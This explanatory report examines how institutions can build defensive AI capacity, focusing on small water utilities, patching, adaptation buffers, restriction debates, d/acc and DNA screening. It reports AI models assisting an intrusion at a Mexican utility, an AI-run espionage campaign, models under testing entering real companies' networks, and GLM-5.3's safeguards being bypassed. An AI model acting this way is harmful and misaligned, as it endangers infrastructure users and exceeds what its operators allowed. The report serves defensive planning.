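# Preparing Defensive AI Before Autonomous Threats Appear

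## What are autonomous threats, and what is defensive AI capacity?

Defensive AI preparation means getting skilled people, AI models, computing power and repaired software into place before AI systems that can attack on their own become common. It involves both computer security and public administration. Companies now release new AI models every few weeks, while a government department or a hospital may need months or years to learn to use a new tool properly. Most of the work so far concerns attacks on computer systems, especially those that run critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, hospitals, banking, communications and anything else whose failure would endanger many people.

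Suppose, for example, that a small-town water utility has six employees, one of whom looks after both the computers and the billing. Its pumps and valves run on operational technology, the programmable devices that control physical equipment. These devices read tank levels, switch pumps on, add chemicals and adjust pressure. The control software is old, the engineer who installed it has retired, and nobody on the staff has worked with AI. If an AI system starts looking for a way in, it can search day and night while copies of it search a thousand other utilities.

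This utility is not unusual. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), the United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many have only a handful of employees, Axios reported in *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), testimony to Congress for its audit office, David Hinchman described staff shortages, control technology too old to accept modern protections, and budgets that often put clean water rules ahead of security. Federal law requires larger systems to assess their risks, but the assessment is voluntary for small ones.

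Human attackers have already found these places. On 30 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that intruders were changing the passwords on water controllers to lock operators out (CISA, 2026). Some towns had to tell residents to boil their water, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand. More than 100 systems with controllers exposed to the internet were attacked that month, according to a CISA count reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). CISA's alert did not attribute the attacks to AI, and the attackers had little need for it because they could reach the controllers from the open internet.

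The AI in the example also has a partial precedent. In *AI in the Breach*, the industrial-security company Dragos reconstructed a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. An unknown person had broken into the utility's office network and was using two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, to do much of the technical work. When the intruder asked Claude to survey the network, it found a server that linked the office computers to the control systems and identified it as a valuable target, without being told to look for one. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the pumps.

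The speed worried Dragos. The techniques were all publicly known, but the AI built and revised its tools in hours, where people would have taken days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the intruder did not seem to have. Still, Dragos warned against exaggeration, because it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous AI to break into and disrupt industrial systems.

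### The basic terms

An *autonomous threat* is an AI system that pursues a harmful course without a person directing each step, whether somebody launched it or it escaped its operators' control. The Monterrey intrusion does not meet this definition because a person was still giving the orders.

*Adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming available and an institution using it effectively. If a tool that finds weaknesses in control software went on sale tomorrow, the six-person utility would still need the money to buy it, a contractor to set it up and somebody able to act on its results. Getting the money alone can take years. Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association told Axios that utilities depend heavily on water rates, which are set by municipalities and are politically difficult to raise. Large institutions have the same problem. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Lizka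 Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that a widening gap would leave it unable to respond to the most serious dangers from AI.

*Defensive AI capacity* covers the people, models, computing power, procedures and repaired systems that let an institution prevent, detect and recover from attacks, and much of it involves no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by when they take effect. Some make a harmful use of AI harder or more expensive to attempt, some make the attempt less likely to succeed, and some limit the damage if it succeeds. In the paper's main example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, train them to recognise such emails, and plant false documents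 among the real ones so that a thief cannot trust what he steals. A water utility might limit damage by keeping a clean copy of each controller's program, as CISA advises, and enough people who know how to run the pumps by hand.

*Pre-positioning* means putting defensive capacity in place before the threat it is meant for appears. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer, which runs from the first sign that a dangerous capability is coming until it is widely available. The Water Watch Center, a joint effort of the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers, opened in August 2026, a month after the wave of attacks on water controllers. By November it was paying security firms to monitor the networks of rural utilities in 26 states, at no charge to the utilities,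 as Geller (2026) reported in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*. The programme was a reaction to the July attacks, but it would count as pre-positioning against an autonomous AI, provided that the same monitoring can detect one.

Deciding who gets scarce defensive capacity first is also difficult, as the water sector shows. Small systems are the weakest and by far the most numerous, but they supply only 7% of the people on community water, while fewer than a tenth of the systems supply 84%. Large systems can be vulnerable too. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 review of 1,062 large systems in which the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which serve about 26.6 million people.

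### Three sources of danger

A person can use AI as a tool, as the Monterrey intruder did. The person chooses the victim, looks at the results and gives the next instruction. The AI speeds up the work and fills gaps in the person's knowledge, but the attack ends when the person stops.

A person can also launch an AI system and leave it to run. The closest documented case is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* lists it among the known attacks by agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long task through their own chain of actions. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, against about 30 targets. People did the rest, so the AI was more than a tool but not fully autonomous. The boundary between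 the two will probably stay blurred because it depends on how many steps the AI takes between human instructions.

Finally, an AI system can act against its operators' wishes. Training may have given it aims that its developers did not intend, or it may pursue an assigned task by means they did not allow, as when models under security testing in 2026 entered the networks of real companies. In such cases, the organisation running the AI may be the first victim and may not know that anything has gone wrong.

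These differences affect which defences work. A company that hosts a model can close a criminal's account, and the police can sometimes arrest him. Bernardi and colleagues list the credible threat of punishment as one way to deter people from attempting harm. An AI system that has escaped its operators and runs on stolen machines has no account to close, and there is nobody to arrest. Repairing a flaw, however, stops any attacker from using it, whether human or AI.

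Most existing programmes were designed to defend against people who use AI as a tool. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organisations a powerful model to search their own software, so that they can secure it before others use such models to attack it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company says it worries that hacking will become cheap and easy for almost anyone. Toner sees adaptation as the usual way societies cope with the misuse of new tools, but she says she is much less hopeful that it would help against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that problem.

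### What the models can do

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Frontier models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

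The same skills can be used for attack. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people at such work and reached the conclusion in their title. They add that the simpler test settings have become too easy, and that researchers now need to test agents against defenders who fight back. Tests are becoming outdated quickly, and success in a simulation may not carry over to real attacks.

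An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. The best of these are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a small team with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards. So an ability now available only to a few companies' customers, under those companies' supervision, will probably soon be available without supervision. *Compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI models, will then be the main limit on attackers.

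### From a flaw to an installed patch

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Getting from a vulnerability to a patch takes five steps, usually done by different people, and the process can go no faster than its slowest step.

To find a flaw, researchers read the code or feed the program malformed input until it misbehaves. AI has made this step much faster. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's model found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and so put up a fake bank page that looked entirely real. Finding flaws is *dual-use* work, meaning it can be used for both protection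 and harm, because the search is the same whether the searcher intends to repair the flaw or exploit it.

The next step is *triage*, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how urgent it is. A reviewer reproduces the problem, judges its severity and looks for an existing fix. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software, the freely reusable code that much of the internet runs on. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. That is a good record for an automated search, but people still had to check every report.

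The finder next reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after it. By long-standing custom, the details stay secret for 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. This gives users time to update before attackers learn about the flaw. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

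The maintainers write the patch, which must remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Patching the serious flaws that Anthropic's project found took two weeks on average. By 22 May 2026, the company had reported 530 of them to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days and thought it had missed some that maintainers released unannounced. However, it also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

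Finally, users must install the patch before it can protect them. A phone may update itself overnight, but the water utility's device is running a pump, its manufacturer may no longer support it, and the town has not budgeted for a replacement. The staff may not know the device is there. CISA warned that attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that operators or contractors had installed and never recorded.

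Some weaknesses never enter this chain because no maintainer can write a patch for them, such as a factory password that nobody changed or a controller that somebody connected to the open internet. Much of CISA's July 2026 advice concerned these weaknesses, and a utility can follow it without new software if it has someone to do the work.

### Four kinds of proposal

Proposals for building defensive capacity in advance fall into four groups. One is to bring AI expertise into government, so that officials can use the technology and judge its dangers before an emergency forces them to. Another is public compute, which is computing power that a government owns or pays for so that defenders and researchers who could not afford it themselves can use it. A third is *differential access*, which gives defenders a powerful model earlier or with fewer restrictions than everyone else, as Project Glasswing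 did for about 50 partners. The fourth and broadest is *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that harm people or centralise power.

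## Why prepare before the threat appears?

In April 2025, Toner published the clearest argument for preparing early. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists hack a power grid or build a biological weapon, that some will try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Some people in AI safety conclude that governments must keep such models out of circulation permanently. Toner thinks this would threaten people's freedom and would also fail, mainly for reasons related to cost.

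### Why restriction does not last

Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive because each new record takes more computing power than the last, but matching an old record gets cheaper because chips and training methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which by one estimate cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

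Toner therefore distinguishes the policy goal of tracking frontier AI from that of keeping a fixed ability away from criminals. To track the frontier, a government only has to watch a few companies with enormous data centres. Keeping an ability away from criminals is much harder, because an ability such as helping a novice attack the power grid would stay dangerous after the frontier had moved on, and more people could afford it every year.

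She compares this to an imaginary world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind frontier models on several general tests.

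Newer figures on the cost of running models support the same conclusion. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

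For defenders, when costs fall matters more than the average rate of decline. When a model first reaches a given level of ability, the cost of that level initially falls 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is below five-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach that level can briefly charge extra, until competitors arrive. Whatever the cause, the cost of an ability falls fastest in the first months after defenders learn it exists.

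Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall, 5- to 10-fold a year. Their benchmarks also leave out hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers it. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Claude, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents.

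### Using the adaptation buffer

If restriction only delays the spread of an ability, defenders need to use the delay well, and a longer delay helps. One of the two ways Toner sees to lengthen this delay, or adaptation buffer, is to make it end later. Companies already keep new frontier models private, and open-weight equivalents come out months or years later. Toner supports that much restriction.

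The other way is to start the buffer earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. She welcomes uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. By April 2025 she thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

She suggests using the time to run a large programme teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, create incentives to build the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and plan how to recover from an attack that hits the whole economy. She says she is not an expert in computer security and means these only as illustrations.

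She also admits that the strategy could fail. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Infrastructure operators might find their systems too hard to overhaul. She is pessimistic about the strategy's chances if progress is so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

That admission matters more now because the buffer for hacking seems to be shrinking. AISI measures the buffer by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests and finding how much earlier a closed model reached a similar score. One test is a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. By July 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese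 company Zhipu AI, was 4 to 7 months behind. AISI trusts the simulated networks less than its larger set of short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. But Epoch AI also found a short gap in general ability, averaging four months since January 2026.

### The case for lasting restriction

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and small rogue states, much as governments have tried to do with nuclear material.

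The case for preparing early starts from doubt that defenders can catch up once a threat appears. Critical infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", in which software stays unrepaired for years and sometimes decades. At a small water utility, for example, repairs may be delayed partly because other equipment works only with the old version. A web browser that updates every few weeks does not have this problem. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that everybody overlooked. Biological threats look even harder to catch up with, since a virus keeps copying itself while researchers work on a cure.

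They conclude from this that a dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours the defender. If it favours the attacker but the harm stays local, people can reasonably disagree about whether to limit it. If it favours the attacker and the harm could be catastrophic, it should be limited. They think AI that can design pathogens or attack infrastructure belongs in the last group. The case for limits is stronger because nobody can take back published model weights, even if the release proves disastrous, while a government can later relax a restriction that proves too strict.

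Hendrycks and colleagues also think restriction is practical, because advanced AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a model's ability is closely tied to the computing power behind it. They would license the sale of chips, inspect data centres, and have chips report roughly where they are and stop working if smuggled. Developers would guard their weights against theft and build in safeguards against malicious users. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think these measures have to be perfect. They do not try to keep the weights from rival superpowers, which they consider implausible, and they expect rivals to cooperate against terrorists out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over weapons.

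Patch lag is a difficulty for Toner's argument. If a hospital device will go unpatched for ten years, a six-month buffer does little to protect it. But a restriction would also have to last ten years to protect that device, and falling costs make that unlikely. Tracking chips works only while a dangerous ability requires a great many of them. Toner considers chip export controls useless against someone with eight graphics chips in a basement, but realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

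Events have partly settled this question for hacking. In August 2026, Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can find and exploit flaws on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning implies that this level of ability is now permanently available. Their argument still applies to abilities that no published model has yet. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because Toner reports that many people who call for restriction, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can adapt.

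### Avoid, defend, remedy

Restricting access is only one way to intervene. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Export controls and safeguards act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three, on the assumption that AI will spread. Its measures are the kinds shown in the example of deceptive emails, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and coping with a warmer climate.

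One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. To avoid the attack, countries can agree to track down and prosecute such groups, and get better at detecting intruders who have entered a system but not yet acted. To defend against it, operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them, and warn one another about attacks in progress. To remedy the damage, hospitals can keep backup power, cities can rehearse restarting the grid, and governments can compensate the victims.

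Backup systems partly make up for patch lag, the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. A hospital's generator works even if the grid operator missed a flaw, or knew about it but could not shut the plant down to fix it. Backups help much less against an engineered virus.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People first identify and forecast a danger. They then look for responses and compare them, partly by how much useful activity each would hinder. Finally, they put the best ones in place and measure the results, which takes them back to the first step. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it can keep doing this well.

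The cycle can start before or after the harm does. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, started early by investing in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. By contrast, measures to reduce smoking came decades after its effects were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can complete the third step, and that some of the damage in the meantime may be permanent.

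### Counting the months exposed

A simple formula puts a number on the cost of starting late:

**months exposed = start date + adoption lag − date the threat arrives** (never below zero)

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Suppose an institution needs nine months to build up its defences, though real lags vary widely. If it started in June 2026, it would be ready nine months after Anthropic's forecast. If it started six months later, it would be ready 15 months after the forecast.

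| | Threat arrives in month 6 | Threat arrives in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start in June 2026 | 3 months exposed | 0 months exposed |
| Start in December 2026 | 9 months exposed | 3 months exposed |

Planning for the average date would be a mistake. If a threat is equally likely to appear in month 6 or month 12, the average is month 9. An institution that starts now and needs nine months to prepare has a 50% chance of being exposed for three months. Its expected exposure is a month and a half, because being ready three months early if the threat appears in month 12 does not make up for being late if it appears in month 6.

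Part of what Anthropic expected happened sooner than it said. On 29 September, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived, naming GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models. The change was quick, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

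Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so a second measurement is useful. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so GLM-5.3 is probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview on this measure. Anthropic's expectation also covered many companies, and its range runs until June 2027, so that part is still unresolved.

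If August counts as the arrival date, the threat came in month 2. The institution that started in June is then exposed for 7 months, and the one that started in December for 13.

By the formula, an institution that starts preparing at the first sign of danger is exposed if its adoption lag is longer than the adaptation buffer, and the exposure lasts for the difference between the two. If Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April was the first sign and the release of GLM-5.3 in August was the threat's arrival, the buffer was about four months, and an institution with a nine-month lag would be exposed for about five. To avoid exposure, it would have had to start in November 2025, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview.

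The formula is too simple because it treats a defender as either ready or not ready. A water utility that changes its factory passwords in the first week is safer from then on, even if it has more left to do. Being exposed for some months also does not mean that anything terrible will happen during that time.

### The case for waiting

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the most weight to that last point. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month later he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed in October. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He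 still expected an expensive period of repair rather than the collapse of public infrastructure, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

Lambert's evidence is hard to interpret. Partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June, so a quiet September could mean that people had exaggerated the danger or that the early work helped. Two or three months is also a short time to judge by. Still, Lambert is right that predictions of disaster should count for less when the disaster does not happen when predicted. Anyone who wants public money for preparation ought to take that seriously.

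Falling prices are another reason to wait. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 3.6-fold in six months, so a search of a utility's software that needs $100,000 of computing today would then need about $28,000. The later model would probably find more as well. Toner thinks defenders who always have the strongest model can, to some extent and in some cases, meet each threat as it comes, but she treats this as one part of adaptation. Defenders also have costs that don't fall as fast as the price of computing, such as engineers' salaries and the cost of stopping a pump to update its controller.

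The third reason is that early defences may suit the wrong threat. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI help with known pathogens. A year later, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. A government that had spent its whole budget on pathogens would have been poorly prepared for hacking, though Toner recommended work on both.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

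These are good reasons to put off some purchases, but they do not apply equally to all of a defender's work. A tool built around one company's model, rules for spotting attackers by their current habits, or a long subscription at today's price may be obsolete within a year. A list of flaws from one search also dates quickly because the next model will find others, although repaired flaws stay repaired.

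Other work keeps most of its value whichever AI model comes next. An engineer who understands the plant's network can learn a new tool. An inventory of every connected device helps human inspectors as well as current and future AI models, and without one the utility will keep missing the forgotten modems that CISA warned about. Backup power and practice at running the pumps by hand help in a storm as well as a cyberattack.

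Installing updates quickly becomes more valuable as attackers' tools improve. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws being fixed and built an attack that could read a website visitor's files. Shortening the wait between a fix's publication and its installation gives some protection against such attacks, even if nobody knows which model an attacker will use.

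The work that lasts also tends to be slow, so an institution can do it early and still buy its tools late. Suppose also that, in the earlier example, seven of the nine months go to hiring, listing equipment and agreeing on how to install updates, and two go to choosing and setting up an AI tool. An institution that has done the first seven months of work in advance needs only two more months. A four-month buffer like that of 2026 is then long enough, and the institution can spend the two spare months waiting for a better or cheaper tool. This works only if it keeps the early work up to date. Staff leave and equipment lists go stale, so a utility needs money for this every year rather than a single grant.

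## Which technologies does defensive acceleration favour?

Defensive acceleration, Vitalik Buterin's answer to the question of what to prepare, grew out of an older idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that in a world of many independent governments, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, but people have more influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

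The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the great epidemics of the New World.

### Buterin's two axes

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin is enthusiastic about technology but thinks other enthusiasts go too far. He believes that delaying general progress by even ten years would be enormously harmful. But he makes an exception for AI, which he thinks could surpass human minds and might even wipe humanity out. He also dislikes the usual remedies, because too many rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

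So he judges technologies on two axes. One, from offence to defence, is whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. The other, from centralised to dispersed control, is whether the protection depends on a powerful authority or works in the hands of ordinary people. He thinks the two are connected. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it survive with a government that leaves most power to its cantons. He sees the opposite on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. A later section examines whether dispersing control limits power.

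Buterin sorts defences into four areas. The last two differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Area | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, vaccines, testing sewage for viruses |
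| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones |
| Information | Deception, where people may dispute who is deceiving whom | Community Notes on social media, prediction markets |

### Why an accelerationist might want to slow down

Buterin's 2023 essay covered speeding up protective technologies at length, but it offered no specific plan for the other half of Bostrom's proposal, slowing down dangerous ones. AI safety researchers objected that his approach would work if strong AI were half a century away, but that strong AI might arrive in three years, with superintelligence three years after that. Nobody can fit air filters in the world's buildings or secure its computers in that time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin called this objection the most compelling argument against the essay and described what he would support if AI were very dangerous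 and perhaps five years away.

He was wary of ordinary regulation. A California bill, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon after, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments would also exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

His first choice was therefore liability, which lets people sue whoever caused the damage. He would start with the users of AI, because they decide what it does. Since many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold liable the companies that offer AI as a service and those that develop it. His most unusual suggestion was to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Everyone who runs a computer or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it.

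Buterin's claim that equipment owners are more likely to have money is doubtful for critical infrastructure. A water utility with six employees could not pay for a catastrophe either, and the threat of a lawsuit would not help it hire an engineer. Liability would probably work better on large operators and on the manufacturers who sell equipment to small ones, if the law covered them.

If Buterin became convinced liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a security chip into industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so nobody could shut down a rival's data centres and keep their own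 running. The system would do developers little harm before an emergency.

Buterin describes both measures as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The effect of the compute cut might fade sooner. If costs kept falling during the pause at the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye found, a tenth of the compute would match the old performance after about 11 months, and a hundredth would do so after about 22. Progress would probably slow with less compute for research, so these are low estimates. Even so, a pause would mainly help people who already had defences to build.

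### How to judge a technology

The two axes suggest asking how much an attacker would gain from having the same technology, and who has to control it for the protection to work. It also helps to ask which way a new technology moves the balance between attackers and defenders. Andrew Lohn argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that this matters more than which side is currently ahead.

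Take a scanner that searches software for flaws. It is dual-use and needs no central control. Whether it protects anyone depends on how good it is and on what happens to the flaws it finds. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, and that the defender and the attacker each run a scanner that has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. If the defender repairs everything it finds before the attack, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

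**1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰**

If only half of the repairs reach users in time, the inner (1 − *p*) becomes (1 − *p*/2).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, all repairs installed | Attacker has a usable flaw, half installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | over 99% |

If all repairs are installed, better scanners help the attacker at first and the defender later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in 2019 when they modelled rising investment by both sides in cyber conflict, in work cited by *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). But if half of the repairs are not installed, better scanners never come to favour the defender. The danger is somewhat exaggerated in the scanner model, because two similar scanners tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches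 first. Still, the same scanner could protect a web browser that updates itself and endanger a water controller that nobody updates.

Rewriting old code in a safer language is a clearer case. In an older language such as C, a programmer might reserve 100 characters for a customer's name and forget to check the length. If somebody sends 200, the program writes the rest over neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check the length and prevent related errors, such as using memory the program has already released.

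Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust mostly helps defenders, because it removes a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has found. Attackers gain very little, since writing their own tools in Rust does not help them break into somebody else's program. The people who maintain a program can rewrite it themselves, without approval from any authority. The protection is incomplete, because a rewrite can introduce new mistakes in the program's logic, programmers can switch off some of the checks, and a factory password left unchanged is a weakness in any language.

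DNA screening does well on the first axis and badly on the second. Biologists can order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening gives an attacker little, except perhaps hints about which sequences would pass. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, so voluntary screening protects people only if nearly every company does it.

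This is why screening needs central rules. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and desktop DNA printers from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the policy and its gaps. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. It covers sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a terrorist could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Privately funded researchers and printers already in laboratories are exempt. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress could extend the rules to everyone using text that already exists.

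Central rules also have drawbacks. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) notes that the industry supports mandatory screening, but she warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules. She thinks access to the American market may push foreign suppliers to screen too, without a treaty. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that a criminal cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through, though this makes it harder for the public to check whether the system works.

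### Defences against disease

Screening can only delay an attacker. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, divide defence against biological threats into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. They think AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because AI models improve much faster than anyone can build physical protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that also found biology currently favours the attacker.

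Detection means noticing an outbreak early. Public health workers can test sewage for viruses or look for unusual clusters of illness in public reports. Detectors built for a list of known germs may miss a new one. In September 2026, officials at the US Department of Homeland Security said new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

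Masks, air filters and ventilation help people withstand an airborne disease before anybody has identified it. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying home cut the remainder by 40%, each case leads to only 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way within two months, with only 60% of people following the advice. He also supports research into far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting indoor air.

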